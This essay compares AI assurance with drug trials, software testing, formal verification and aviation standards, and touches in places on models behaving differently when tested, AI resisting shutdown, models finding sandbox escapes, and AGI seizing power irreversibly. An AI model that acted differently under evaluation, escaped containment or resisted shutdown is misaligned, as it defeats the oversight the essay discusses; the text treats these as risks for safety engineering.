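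In *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, Matt Scherer (2017) used the tricyclic antidepressants to argue against a ban on opaque AI systems. He also noted that Edward Jenner developed his smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, nearly a century before anyone discovered viruses. Scherer thought society could live with drugs it doesn't understand because it tests them so thoroughly. He expected courts to demand more testing of deep learning systems than of earlier software, although he doubted that a regulator like the FDA would suit AI. He was writing about the neural networks of 2017, years before millions of people used chatbots, but he is still right that not knowing how a technology works has not by itself been a reason to forbid it.

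Knowledge of a mechanism can also mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack raise the risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress irregular heartbeats, so many doctors prescribed them to prevent such deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared these drugs with a placebo. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats. Researchers could make the same mistake if they predicted how a whole language model will behave from the one part they understand.

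### What pharmacologists know without a mechanism

A pessimist can accept all this and still deny that AI is in the same position, because pharmacologists know a lot about a drug even when they don't know its mechanism. They cannot fully explain how metformin works, but they know how much of it the body absorbs, that the kidneys remove it, and that it is dangerous for people whose kidneys are failing.

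They also have the concept of a dose. Harm usually increases with dose, so a trial at 500 milligrams is informative about 250. For many drugs, the amount in the blood falls by a simple rule after the last tablet:

C(t) = C₀ · (1/2)^(t/h)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration, t is the time since then, and h is the drug's half-life. After five half-lives, only about 3% of the drug is left. A doctor who sees a bad reaction can stop the drug and predict when it will be gone from the body. Nobody has a comparable quantity for a language model. A longer task, an extra tool or a larger number of users may each increase the risk, but they do not combine into one number that a developer could halve to make the model safer.

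Drug testing also benefits from the fairly stable biology of the human body. People have the same organs, and these hardly change during the decades a drug is on sale. Toxicologists know from earlier drugs that harm tends to appear in the liver, the heart's rhythm or the developing fetus, so they look there. AI developers have begun to list common problems, such as invented facts and prompt injection, but each new ability can add another, and the tools models use and the tasks they are given change from month to month.

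Much of this knowledge came from experience, some of it terrible. Companies sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957, and it caused birth defects in thousands of babies before doctors identified the cause in 1961. Regulators then began to require much more thorough tests for harm to the fetus. AI developers could gain similar knowledge from their own failures. That would eventually answer the pessimists' point about dose and toxicity, but only if people can survive and study the early failures.

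### What 3,000 patients cannot show

Suppose a drug harms each patient independently with probability p. The chance that none of n patients in a trial suffers the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate still compatible with a clean trial, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

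If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none suffers a particular harm, the trial rules out only rates of that harm above 1 in 1,000. If 10 million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 could suffer that harm, which would still be consistent with the trial's result. Companies often test fewer than 3,000 people. For long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life, an international guideline that the FDA uses suggests about 1,500 people in total, with 100 of them taking the drug for a year. If none of those 100 suffers the harm during that year, this rules out only rates above 3%. The FDA warns that a trial large enough to prove that a drug works may be too small or too short to show that it is safe.

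The rule also assumes that investigators would recognise a case. They would recognise a rare injury, but they could easily miss a small increase in a common one. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common anyway at the age when many people need painkillers, so no single case pointed to the drug. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck suggested that naproxen was protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial of about 2,600 people in which 46 on the drug had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, against 26 on a placebo.

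*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) covers the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32%) were withdrawn over safety, received a boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind), or were the subject of an FDA public alert about a new risk. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

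Scherer wrote that testing would "very likely" expose a drug's hidden dangers before it went on sale. He was too optimistic if a hidden danger is anything that later leads to a serious warning. But only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, which suggests that trials catch most dangers that would outweigh a drug's benefits. The figure may also reflect regulators' reluctance to remove a drug that some patients depend on.

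### Trading mechanism against trials

How much evidence a trial provides depends on how plausible the drug was beforehand. Bayes' theorem makes this exact:

odds that the drug works after a positive trial = odds before the trial × (power / α)

Power is the chance that a trial detects a drug that works, and α is the chance that a useless drug passes by luck. With a power of 0.9 and the usual α of 0.025, the ratio of power to α is 36. If a drug had an even chance of working before the trial, a positive result raises the odds that it works to 36 to 1, so about one in 37 such results is false.

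Now suppose that researchers understand neither the disease nor the drug, and only one in ten candidates like it works. The odds that the drug works start at 1 to 9, and a positive trial raises them only to 4 to 1, so one in five such results is false. A second, independent positive trial multiplies the odds by 36 again, to 144 to 1. Since a drug can reach high odds through either a known mechanism, which raises the odds before any trial, or a second trial, a regulator can accept less of one when it has more of the other.

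In its June 2026 draft, the FDA warns that a single trial at the usual threshold may let through too many false positives when the disease and the drug's mechanism are poorly understood. Evidence about the mechanism may support a single trial if the disease is well understood and the drug clearly corrects its main cause, such as a defect in a single gene. The FDA adds that two trials with different designs can be more convincing than two identical ones, because identical trials can share a flaw. Similarly, two similar AI models can miss the same errors.

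The agency has gone furthest for treatments that suit only a handful of people. A baby known as KJ, who had an extremely rare genetic disease called CPS1 deficiency, received a gene-editing therapy that his doctors had made for him alone. No trial could have recruited enough patients like him. In November 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, used his case to illustrate a "plausible mechanism" pathway, according to BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals*.

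Draft guidance followed in February 2026. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) explains that a company must identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality with a clear connection to the disease, and that its therapy must act directly on the underlying or immediate cause. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) points out that the framework is neither a new pathway nor a new legal standard. Companies must still provide substantial evidence, though a first trial in humans may also serve as the main one.

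In a broader announcement that same month in the New England Journal of Medicine, Makary and Prasad wrote that one adequate trial with confirmatory evidence was now the FDA's "default position" for new products. Public Citizen, a consumer group, quotes the passage critically. The confirmatory evidence could include data on the drug's mechanism or results from animals, according to BioSpace's *It's Official*.

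The FDA's one-trial policy was a smaller change for cancer drugs than it sounded. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* points out that developers of these drugs have long used the accelerated approval route, which the FDA opened in 1992, often with only one main trial. In European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, Deva Puranam, an adviser to the industry, objected that the standard lets people mistake outlier results for breakthroughs. Makary and Prasad had argued that two badly designed trials can give false assurance. Both points are sound, because a second trial guards against luck but does not fix a bad design.

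It is unclear how much of the announcement remains policy. Both men have left the agency, and the February and June documents are nonbinding drafts. Arnold & Porter interprets the June draft as making a single trial the new default in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026), while Mondaq notes that the draft doesn't explicitly endorse one. Mondaq also reports that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, wrote in a letter that an earlier article by the same two authors "did not communicate FDA policy". He later said he wanted evidence that is "fit for purpose" to become the norm, according to The Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026).

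The FDA relaxes its demands when people understand a drug's mechanism and may tighten them when they don't. By the same reasoning, if interpretability researchers could explain a model's behaviour as firmly as geneticists can explain a single-gene disease, its developer could reasonably ask for less testing. But a model that nobody understands should face harder tests than a drug with a known mechanism.

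### Would a trial of a model carry over to its use?

A trial is useful only if the patients in it respond much as later patients will. With drugs they usually do, because the compound does not change and cannot react to being studied. If a drug does prove harmful, it harms one patient at a time, and regulators can stop its sale.

A tablet sold ten years after a trial contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trial. A model's weights can be copied even more precisely, with no differences at all. But companies give a model more training, new instructions or new tools, often under the same name, and a test of the old version is then evidence about a different product.

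The FDA has faced a similar problem with gene-editing therapies whose components vary from patient to patient. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) describes the agency's draft guidance of October 2026, which would let a company state in advance how far the components may vary. In most cases, the company could then add new versions within those limits using laboratory data alone. The FDA would still expect clinical data for any version whose laboratory results do not reliably predict its effects in patients. AI developers could set similar limits for their updates, but they would have to show that a quick set of checks predicts how the updated model behaves in use.

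The FDA also judges a drug under the conditions of use on its label. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but with weaker evidence. A general-purpose model has no such label. The same model may be used to draft a letter, advise a patient and operate a company's computers, and no single trial could represent all these uses. A model that never changed, and that a hospital used only to summarise discharge letters, would be much more like a drug.

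A drug also acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. The people in a trial do react to being studied, so researchers use placebos and don't tell patients or doctors who is getting the drug, but they don't have to guard against the drug itself acting differently in a trial. Antibiotics are a partial exception, because bacteria evolve resistance and old trial results go out of date. Even then, the bacteria cannot distinguish a trial from ordinary treatment. Language models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, so a model may do well on a test partly because it is being tested.

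When a drug injures one patient, the next patient is usually in no more danger than before, so harm builds up gradually and doctors have time to notice it. This is why researchers in phase 1 trials give a new drug to one volunteer before the rest, a precaution that became much more common after the TGN1412 trial, in which six men received the drug within minutes of one another. Bad medical advice from a chatbot, like a drug's side effect, harms one user at a time. But all copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who tricks one copy can try the same trick on all the others that day. An AI agent can also injure people who never chose to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a catastrophe in which the first serious harm would fall on everyone.

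Regulators can stop the sale of a drug, and what patients have already taken usually clears from their bodies within days or weeks. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for every user within minutes, which is faster than any drug recall. A company cannot do this with a model that people have downloaded, such as Llama 3.1, because it doesn't control their copies. Pessimists add that a sufficiently capable AI might resist being switched off.

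Stopping a product also depends on noticing the harm in time. Among the drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, the first serious safety problem typically took about four years to discover. AI companies replace their models much faster than that, so users may have switched to a new model before anyone finds the rarer faults of the old one.

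## Is conventional software better understood than a trained model?

Software companies also replace their products every few weeks, and no regulator makes them run a clinical trial first. But programmers have the source code, which is a complete written description of how the product works, and pharmacologists and AI developers have no equivalent. People wrote each part of the code for a purpose, and other people can read it.

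In 2026 Mozilla repaired a fault in how its Firefox browser handled long tables. A web page can include a table cell that stretches down to the last row. Firefox stored the height of such a cell as a 16-bit number, which cannot go above 65,535. A check normally kept the height within that limit, but a very long table could bypass the check and overflow the number. An engineer who knows this can find and correct the lines of code involved, then load the same table again to check whether the fault is gone. She can also add the table to the tests that run on every later version.

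If a model gives a bad answer, its trainer can keep the prompt and test later versions on it. But no single line of code produced the answer, and retraining the model may change other answers too.

### Deep Blue and the five-line program

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Deep Blue's builders knew everything that each number in the program meant, while biochemists may know only that a protein has something to do with Parkinson's disease. Interpretability researchers' knowledge of trained models is mostly like the biochemists'.

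Engineers can understand how a program works and still be unable to predict what it will do. Deep Blue's builders knew what the program was calculating and why, and they could work out afterwards what had made it prefer one move to another. But they could not say in advance which move it would choose in a difficult position. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves by playing the moves they predicted.

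The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also describes a rare case in which researchers debugged a model directly. In 2024, people noticed that language models, when asked to compare 9.11 and 9.9, often gave 9.11 as the bigger number. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked inside a small Llama model for internal values that were unusually high when it processed the word "bigger". Some of the highest were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates, or Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these values, the model gave the right answer.

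Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but remarked that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. He is right about the effort, but the comparison is too favorable to conventional software, because no five-line program can hold a conversation. A fairer comparison would be a program with hundreds of thousands of lines, where faults can take weeks to find.

### Five beliefs about bugs

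Boyd Kane made a broader comparison in a 2025 essay for non-programmers, listing beliefs that are true of ordinary software but misleading about AI: that vulnerabilities come from mistakes in the code, that careful reading of the code will find them, that a fixed bug stays fixed, that a program does the same thing every time it runs, and that a team that writes a specification first can get software that meets it.

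Kane's contrast between conventional software and trained models is clearest on where faults come from. The code of a large program might take up 50 megabytes, about as much as a small album of photos, whereas a model's bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of a large part of its training data. One popular dataset, FineWeb, has about 11 trillion words, which would take a person more than 85,000 years to read, so nobody can go through it to find the passages responsible for a mistake. After retraining the model to remove a bad behaviour, the developer knows only that the behaviour is gone for the prompts somebody has tried.

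Some of the other beliefs overstate how reliable software is. Fixed bugs come back when a later change undoes the repair, which is why programmers keep their old tests. Programs can also behave differently from one run to the next. Two of the twelve Firefox flaws that Mozilla published are race conditions, which cause errors only when two processes happen to act in a particular order. Kane concedes that his generalisations do not hold for software that runs in parallel or on many machines.

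He also points out that adding a question mark to a prompt can change a model's answer. Conventional programs can be just as sensitive. For example, one that handles 65,535 rows may fail at 65,536. But a programmer who reads the code can see why that boundary is there and test on either side of it. Nobody can list the boundaries in a language model, so testers have to find them by trying prompts.

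### What a proof covers

Programmers can sometimes do better than reading and testing. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The best-known example is the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. They treated the specification and the code as two machines that move from state to state, and defined a relation R that holds when a state s of the code correctly represents a state σ of the specification. They then proved that

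if R(s, σ) holds and the code can move from s to s′, then the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ such that R(s′, σ′) holds.

Suppose the specification mentions a list of programs waiting to run, and the code stores this list as a chain of memory cells, each holding the address of the next. R then requires the chain, followed from its start, to give exactly the programs on the list. Verifying the operation that adds a program means proving that the chain still matches the longer list after the code has changed the addresses. If R holds when the machine starts and every possible step preserves it, then R holds throughout every run, however long, whereas a test covers only one run.

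Klein and colleagues' proof makes no assumptions about the programs that run on top of the kernel, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious". If the assumptions it does make hold, nothing a user's program does can crash the kernel or put it into an infinite loop. Engineers can't calculate a safety factor against an attacker who chooses the load, but they don't need one here because the theorem covers anything the attacker's program could do.

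The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Of those 20, 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into reusable tools. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof runs to some 200,000 lines. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts the cost at about $350 per line of code and describes this as too high for most systems.

Verification uncovered 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and an adaptation to another processor.

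The original proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct, and it did not cover the 1,200 lines that start the machine. For some configurations, the team has since extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, but people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. Although this is the project's own account, it is what one would expect if the proof worked, and anyone who found a counterexample could publish it.

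A proof also cannot show that the specification describes what users need. Klein and colleagues accept that a verified program has exactly the bugs its specification has, but they say their specification is much shorter than the code and easier to think about, so people are more likely to notice its mistakes.

Proofs become harder to produce as programs grow. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites evidence from the seL4 kernel and other large projects that the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement. If effort grows in the same way, a system with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would need a hundred times the labour, or about 1,100 person-years. If engineers could split the system into ten parts and verify each separately, they would need only about 110. Changes also take a lot of work to verify. When the seL4 team added one feature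 to the kernel, verifying it again took around a person-year.

AI developers cannot currently verify a language model this way, and the number of weights is only one reason. Klein and colleagues designed their kernel to be provable. For example, they kept interrupts mostly switched off while it ran, so that they had fewer possible sequences of events to consider. They spent most of their effort proving that more than 150 facts about the kernel's data, such as what each list may contain, stay true as it runs. Training a model produces no such list of facts. Researchers can prove limited things about small networks, such as that no sufficiently small change to a given image will alter the label the network gives it. But nobody has written a specification of good behaviour for a general-purpose model that could be used in a proof.

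### Old flaws in well-kept code

Very little software has a proof like seL4's, so the usual comparison for a trained model is a large program that many people wrote and nobody has verified. Curl, a tool that transfers data over networks, is among the better-maintained examples. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that it has 176,000 lines of code by 573 authors. Its developers have rewritten the average line about four times. Stenberg is curl's lead developer and probably knows it as well as anyone can know a program of that size.

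In 2026, AI models found many bugs that reviewers had missed in such programs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how engineers had a model search one file at a time for security bugs and build a test that triggered each one. Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified this way. Mozilla rated 180 of them "high", meaning that ordinary actions such as visiting a web page could trigger them. One published bug was 15 years old and another was 20. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026.

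Most of these bugs would not have let an attacker take over a computer. Firefox runs the code for each website in a sandbox, a compartment with few permissions, so an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get out. Mozilla also rates a bug as high severity without checking whether anyone could exploit it in practice.

Curl's first results were less dramatic. A Mythos scan in May listed five confirmed vulnerabilities, but Stenberg's team accepted only one, of low severity. He concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the preceding months, so fewer easy bugs remained.

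More flaws kept appearing, however. An update in June fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them dating from March 2001, according to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*. In late August, Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything else. Fort (2026) says in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that his company's tool found six more within days. Fort was advertising a rival product, but Stenberg then announced an early October release to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of which he rated "high", a rating curl had given only twice since 2021. In his letter of 24 October, Stenberg wrote that his team had confirmed 13 more and was receiving about ten reports a day.

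Some of these flaws may be in recent code, so the August scans did not necessarily miss all of them. But even for one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, a clean report from a good tool was poor evidence that no flaws remained. Programmers cannot foresee everything their programs will do, and pessimists who think otherwise are wrong.

Programmers can explain a flaw after somebody finds it. Curl's maintainers investigated the five Mythos findings within hours. They recognised three as limitations that the documentation already described, and one as an ordinary bug. They could judge the findings against the documentation because it set out what the code was supposed to do. Code also has comments, which a model's weights lack, and Stenberg says AI tools are good at noticing when code does not do what the comment beside it describes, or when it violates a published protocol.

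The flaws were also of familiar types. Stenberg had seen AI tools report new examples of known types of vulnerability, but never a new type. Programmers therefore know where to look, much as toxicologists know to check the liver. Programmers can also sometimes remove a whole type at once. Security researchers had found several ways out of Firefox's sandbox by altering some shared templates for objects, so Mozilla locked those templates. When its engineers read the logs of the 2026 scans, they saw that the model had tried this route many times and failed.

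AI may also be making ordinary software less well understood. Stenberg reports a steep rise in AI-assisted contributions to curl and suspects that some of the contributors do not understand the changes they submit. A reviewer can still, in principle, understand such code by reading it, but curl has had to limit each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

### A billion hours of testing

For the most dangerous uses, long testing can't make up for being unable to read every line of a program or prove it correct. Engineers commonly require that a flight-critical system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing would be needed to demonstrate figures like this.

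Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

P(no failure) = e^(−λt)

and the average wait for a failure is 1/λ. If λ is one in a billion, the average wait is a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a test would have to run for about three times as long without a failure to give 95% confidence that the rate was no higher. Butler and Finelli used the stricter aviation target, which allows only one failure in ten billion hours. A single copy would take about 1.14 million years on average to fail once, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years.

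Engineers had hoped to shorten the testing by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this approach on data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first bug fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the last of those bugs to appear.

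A failure-free record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose a buyer considers every possible failure rate equally likely before testing. After T hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of another t hours without one as T/(T + t). Under this assumption, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. Anyone who wants more confidence needs other knowledge, such as how the program was designed and checked.

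Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software do not usually provide a rigorous numerical demonstration of its reliability. They thought that demonstrating such reliability was more often the difficulty than achieving it. A program may be reliable enough to use in an aircraft even if nobody can show this by testing.

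AI developers can test for modest targets more easily than these figures suggest, because they can run many copies of a model at once and many uses don't need an answer every tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input an hour and testers could check each in a tenth of a second, the expected test would take 32 years instead of about a million. A developer who needs a failure rate below one in 100,000 requests could demonstrate it by running about 300,000 requests without a failure.

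But somebody has to decide whether each answer is right, which is easy for arithmetic and slow for legal advice. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. If they don't, more testing gives a more precise result for the test inputs but not for the system in use.

### What aviation relies on instead

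Regulators approve aircraft software that nobody has tested for a billion hours, and rely instead on standards for its development. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Ladkin, 2025) lists the main ones as DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars, and IEC 61508 for industrial plant and much else.

Under DO-178C, developers write down what the software must do and break this into detailed requirements. They link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They must also be able to give a reason for every piece of code. The strictest rules apply to software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and people other than the developers must check much of the work on it.

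These rules also require testers to show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle, testers need three tests, one with both conditions true and two with just one of them false. For a decision with ten conditions, they might need only 11 tests instead of the 1,024 that would cover every combination. This is practical because testers can read the code and see which conditions matter.

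DO-178C does not set a test for showing that software has a failure rate of one in a billion. It gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Engineers calculate failure rates for hardware, which wears out, and rely on disciplined development to keep design errors out of the software.

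This is weaker than a proof. Careful work makes errors less likely, but nobody knows exactly by how much, and a requirement can itself be wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as its design allowed, and two crashes killed 346 people. Optimists can fairly say that aviation trusts software without a measured guarantee. Aviation relies on documented reasoning about readable code and a long record of safe flights.

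A model's developer can copy some practices from conventional software. It can document its training data, have outsiders review its decisions and keep every version of the weights. But it cannot link a requirement such as "never invent a dosage" to the weights that carry it out, or explain why each weight is there. Testing the code's logic doesn't help much either, because the program that runs a language model repeats the same arithmetic for almost any text. A handful of prompts could exercise nearly every line of it, so a tester could report close to full coverage and still know almost nothing about the model's behaviour, which depends on the weights.

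Ladkin, who works on safety-critical systems, says nobody he knows who is revising IEC 61508 can see how a deep neural network could meet the standard's software requirements. Many of them are also working on a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, on using such networks in critical systems when other components enclose them.

### The program around the model

Every AI product has ordinary software around the model, written by people, that passes the user's request to the model, runs the tools it calls, stores its files and controls which websites it can reach. Programmers can review this code, test it and, if it is small enough, verify it.

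A conventional program can guarantee limits on the actions it controls. If a shopping agent can pay only through a program that correctly rejects any total above $50, no single payment will exceed $50, whatever the model outputs. A controller at a chemical plant could likewise accept a model's suggested temperature only within a range that engineers know to be safe. Engineers can rely on either limit without understanding the model.

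If the assumptions of its proof hold, the verified kernel seL4 prevents any program on the computer from changing data, interfering with other programs' resources or learning their secrets without permission. A model running on seL4 would be another user program, and the proof holds whatever user programs do. This is an exception to the view that people must understand a system to make it safe.

These guarantees cover only what the permissions control. The payment program can't check whether a $40 purchase is what the user wanted. A mail filter can restrict an assistant to approved addresses, but it can't ensure that the messages are true. For the chemical plant, engineers could describe the unsafe outputs as a range of numbers, but nobody can write such a rule for bad medical advice or a persuasive lie. A person who believes the lie may do what the software prevents the model from doing.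 Somebody also has to set the permissions correctly, and tighter permissions make the agent less useful.

The software around the model may also have flaws. Large models run on clusters of specialised processors, with drivers and networking code far bigger than anything the seL4 team has verified. Several of the bugs that Mozilla published let an attacker escape Firefox's sandbox, one of them through a gap in the code that checks data as it leaves a compartment. Mozilla's engineers had asked AI models to look for such escapes, in tests that assumed an attacker already controlled the sandboxed process. The same skill would help a model trying to escape its own sandbox, so developers need stronger containment for more capable models, even if their existing containment has held every weaker model.

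## Is there a specification or a design theory for advanced AI?

The people who build a sandbox can list what must not get out of it, and Joshua Achiam wants AI developers to write something similar for the model inside. In 2021 Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on Twitter that AI safety would succeed if it adopted the best practices of other engineering professions. He called the rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. A year later he urged researchers to "actually write a damn specification". He imagined hundreds of pages stating, for each area of use, what a model should do and how much error people would accept.

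Steven Byrnes answered him in February 2026, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. Byrnes has worked full-time on AGI safety since 2021, and before that he was a physicist at an engineering firm. He says he is not really an expert on high-reliability engineering, but his colleagues at the firm built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

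### What it takes to work the first time

Byrnes says that such engineers know exactly what a device should do in every situation they care about. They also know what conditions it will face, including temperatures, vibrations and people trying to interfere with it. They then build mathematical models that predict how the whole device will perform from the tolerances of its parts. Because these models include the chance that a part fails, they show where the device needs a safety margin, a spare component or regular inspections.

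The engineers use tests mainly to check those models. In a vibration test, they learn more by recording how the device moved at fifty points than by noting only that it passed. They can compare all fifty measurements with the prediction, and a mismatch may reveal a problem nobody had thought of. They also try the complete device in realistic conditions if they can. Byrnes's colleagues could not try their instrument in the sun's atmosphere, but it worked there the first time.

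Engineers building a device check the code against the specification, and the specification against what users need. This work requires people who are careful even when nobody is watching, and an organisation that studies its near misses.

Byrnes then imagines an AGI that does what Jeff Bezos did, making about $250 billion by founding and running a company. A bridge designer can specify how far the deck may sway under a given load and wind, but nobody could write an equivalent specification for this AGI. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because he and his employees invented it years later. The AGI's owner wants it to be similarly inventive, so on any given day it might be pursuing a plan that nobody has thought of yet, with methods that don't exist yet.

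Byrnes concludes that high-reliability engineering does not fit such a system, but that nothing weaker would work. Developers can test AGIs in safe conditions, but at some point AGIs will have their first real chance to take power irreversibly, and they will have to behave well the first time. Byrnes thinks the engineers' practices are the minimum that would make this "very difficult" instead of "hopeless". He admits he doesn't know how to apply them, and guesses that the specification would have to describe the AGI's motivation or disposition rather than its actions. He also doubts that AI companies have the ability, the culture or the time for such work, so he thinks Achiam should direct his complaint at OpenAI and its rivals.

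### Specifications that developers already write

One commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that developers already do much of what Achiam asked for. A large part of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT is writing down how the model should respond when somebody asks how to make a bioweapon, wants medical advice, or asks whether the model is conscious. The resulting document gets longer as models become more capable. OpenAI publishes its version as the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. During training, people or other models compare answers with the document, and the training program rewards the answers that fit.

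The commenter broadly agrees with Byrnes about AGI and is explaining why other people find his view odd. These people expect that if writing a longer document has worked for each model so far, it will work for the next.

The seL4 kernel has been proved to comply with its specification, whereas the developer of an AI model can only sample its answers and count how many comply with a behavioural specification. A behavioural specification also leaves more to judgement. Two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer on chest pain is cautious enough, but they would agree about whether a chain of memory cells matches a list. A behavioural specification therefore gives a model's trainers a target, but in many places it isn't precise enough to check the result against.

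Another commenter suggests specifying only the outcomes to avoid. He cites Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who developed a hazard analysis method called STPA. An analyst using STPA first lists unacceptable losses, then the system states that could lead to them in bad conditions. The analyst then works out which commands, if given wrongly or not given, would put the system into one of those states, and designs constraints to prevent that. In the commenter's example, a designer can't stop lightning from striking, but can require that the device never be outside during a thunderstorm.

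For an AI that runs a company, the loss might be an empty bank account. The hazardous state would be that the AI can move all the money without anyone's approval. Preventing that state doesn't require predicting what the AI would buy.

Byrnes had already responded to a version of this proposal in which the AGI only has to obey the law. He says that an AGI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as three hundred pages, but nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably follows even that rule.

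This is a good answer to rules that the AI itself has to obey, but a weaker one when something else enforces the constraint, like the payment program that rejects any total above $50. Another commenter proposes an isolated switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers could make such a simple switch very reliable, but somebody would have to know when to use it, and it would not affect copies of the AI running elsewhere.

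### A dry track and cold rain

One commenter suggests starting with narrow tasks, such as making a language model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time, and adds that car engineers make vehicles safer without solving every problem that cars cause for society. Byrnes replies that this is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour. He distinguishes reliability, how consistently a system works in familiar conditions, from robustness, how well it works in new ones. A car that is 99.99% reliable on the track might be only 10% reliable in cold rain. He accepts that language models can become very reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but notes that nobody has made one that users can't trick into breaking its rules, despite years of work.

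The rain is an example of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions of the test and the conditions of use. Engineers can deal with it if they have a theory. The distance a car needs to stop is roughly

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ is the friction between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On the dry track, with μ at 0.7, a car moving at 10 kilometres per hour stops in about 0.6 metres. If a laboratory finds that μ drops to 0.4 on wet tarmac, an engineer can calculate that the same car at 100 kilometres per hour will need about 98 metres, although nobody has ever driven it that fast or in the wet. AI developers have no such formula for how a model's conduct will change when they give it a month to work alone instead of an hour.

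The objection matters less for uses that involve little distribution shift. One commenter mentions AI that writes mathematical proofs. A separate program can check each proof, so a strange mistake does little harm. But Byrnes expects the enormous financial incentive to lead companies to build AI that runs businesses for years without supervision, and then developers will need something that does for AI what the formula does for cars.

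### What scaling laws predict

The best candidate so far is a set of formulas called scaling laws. They predict a model's loss, which is the average of the error L = −log p that the model makes when it predicts the next token. One standard form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

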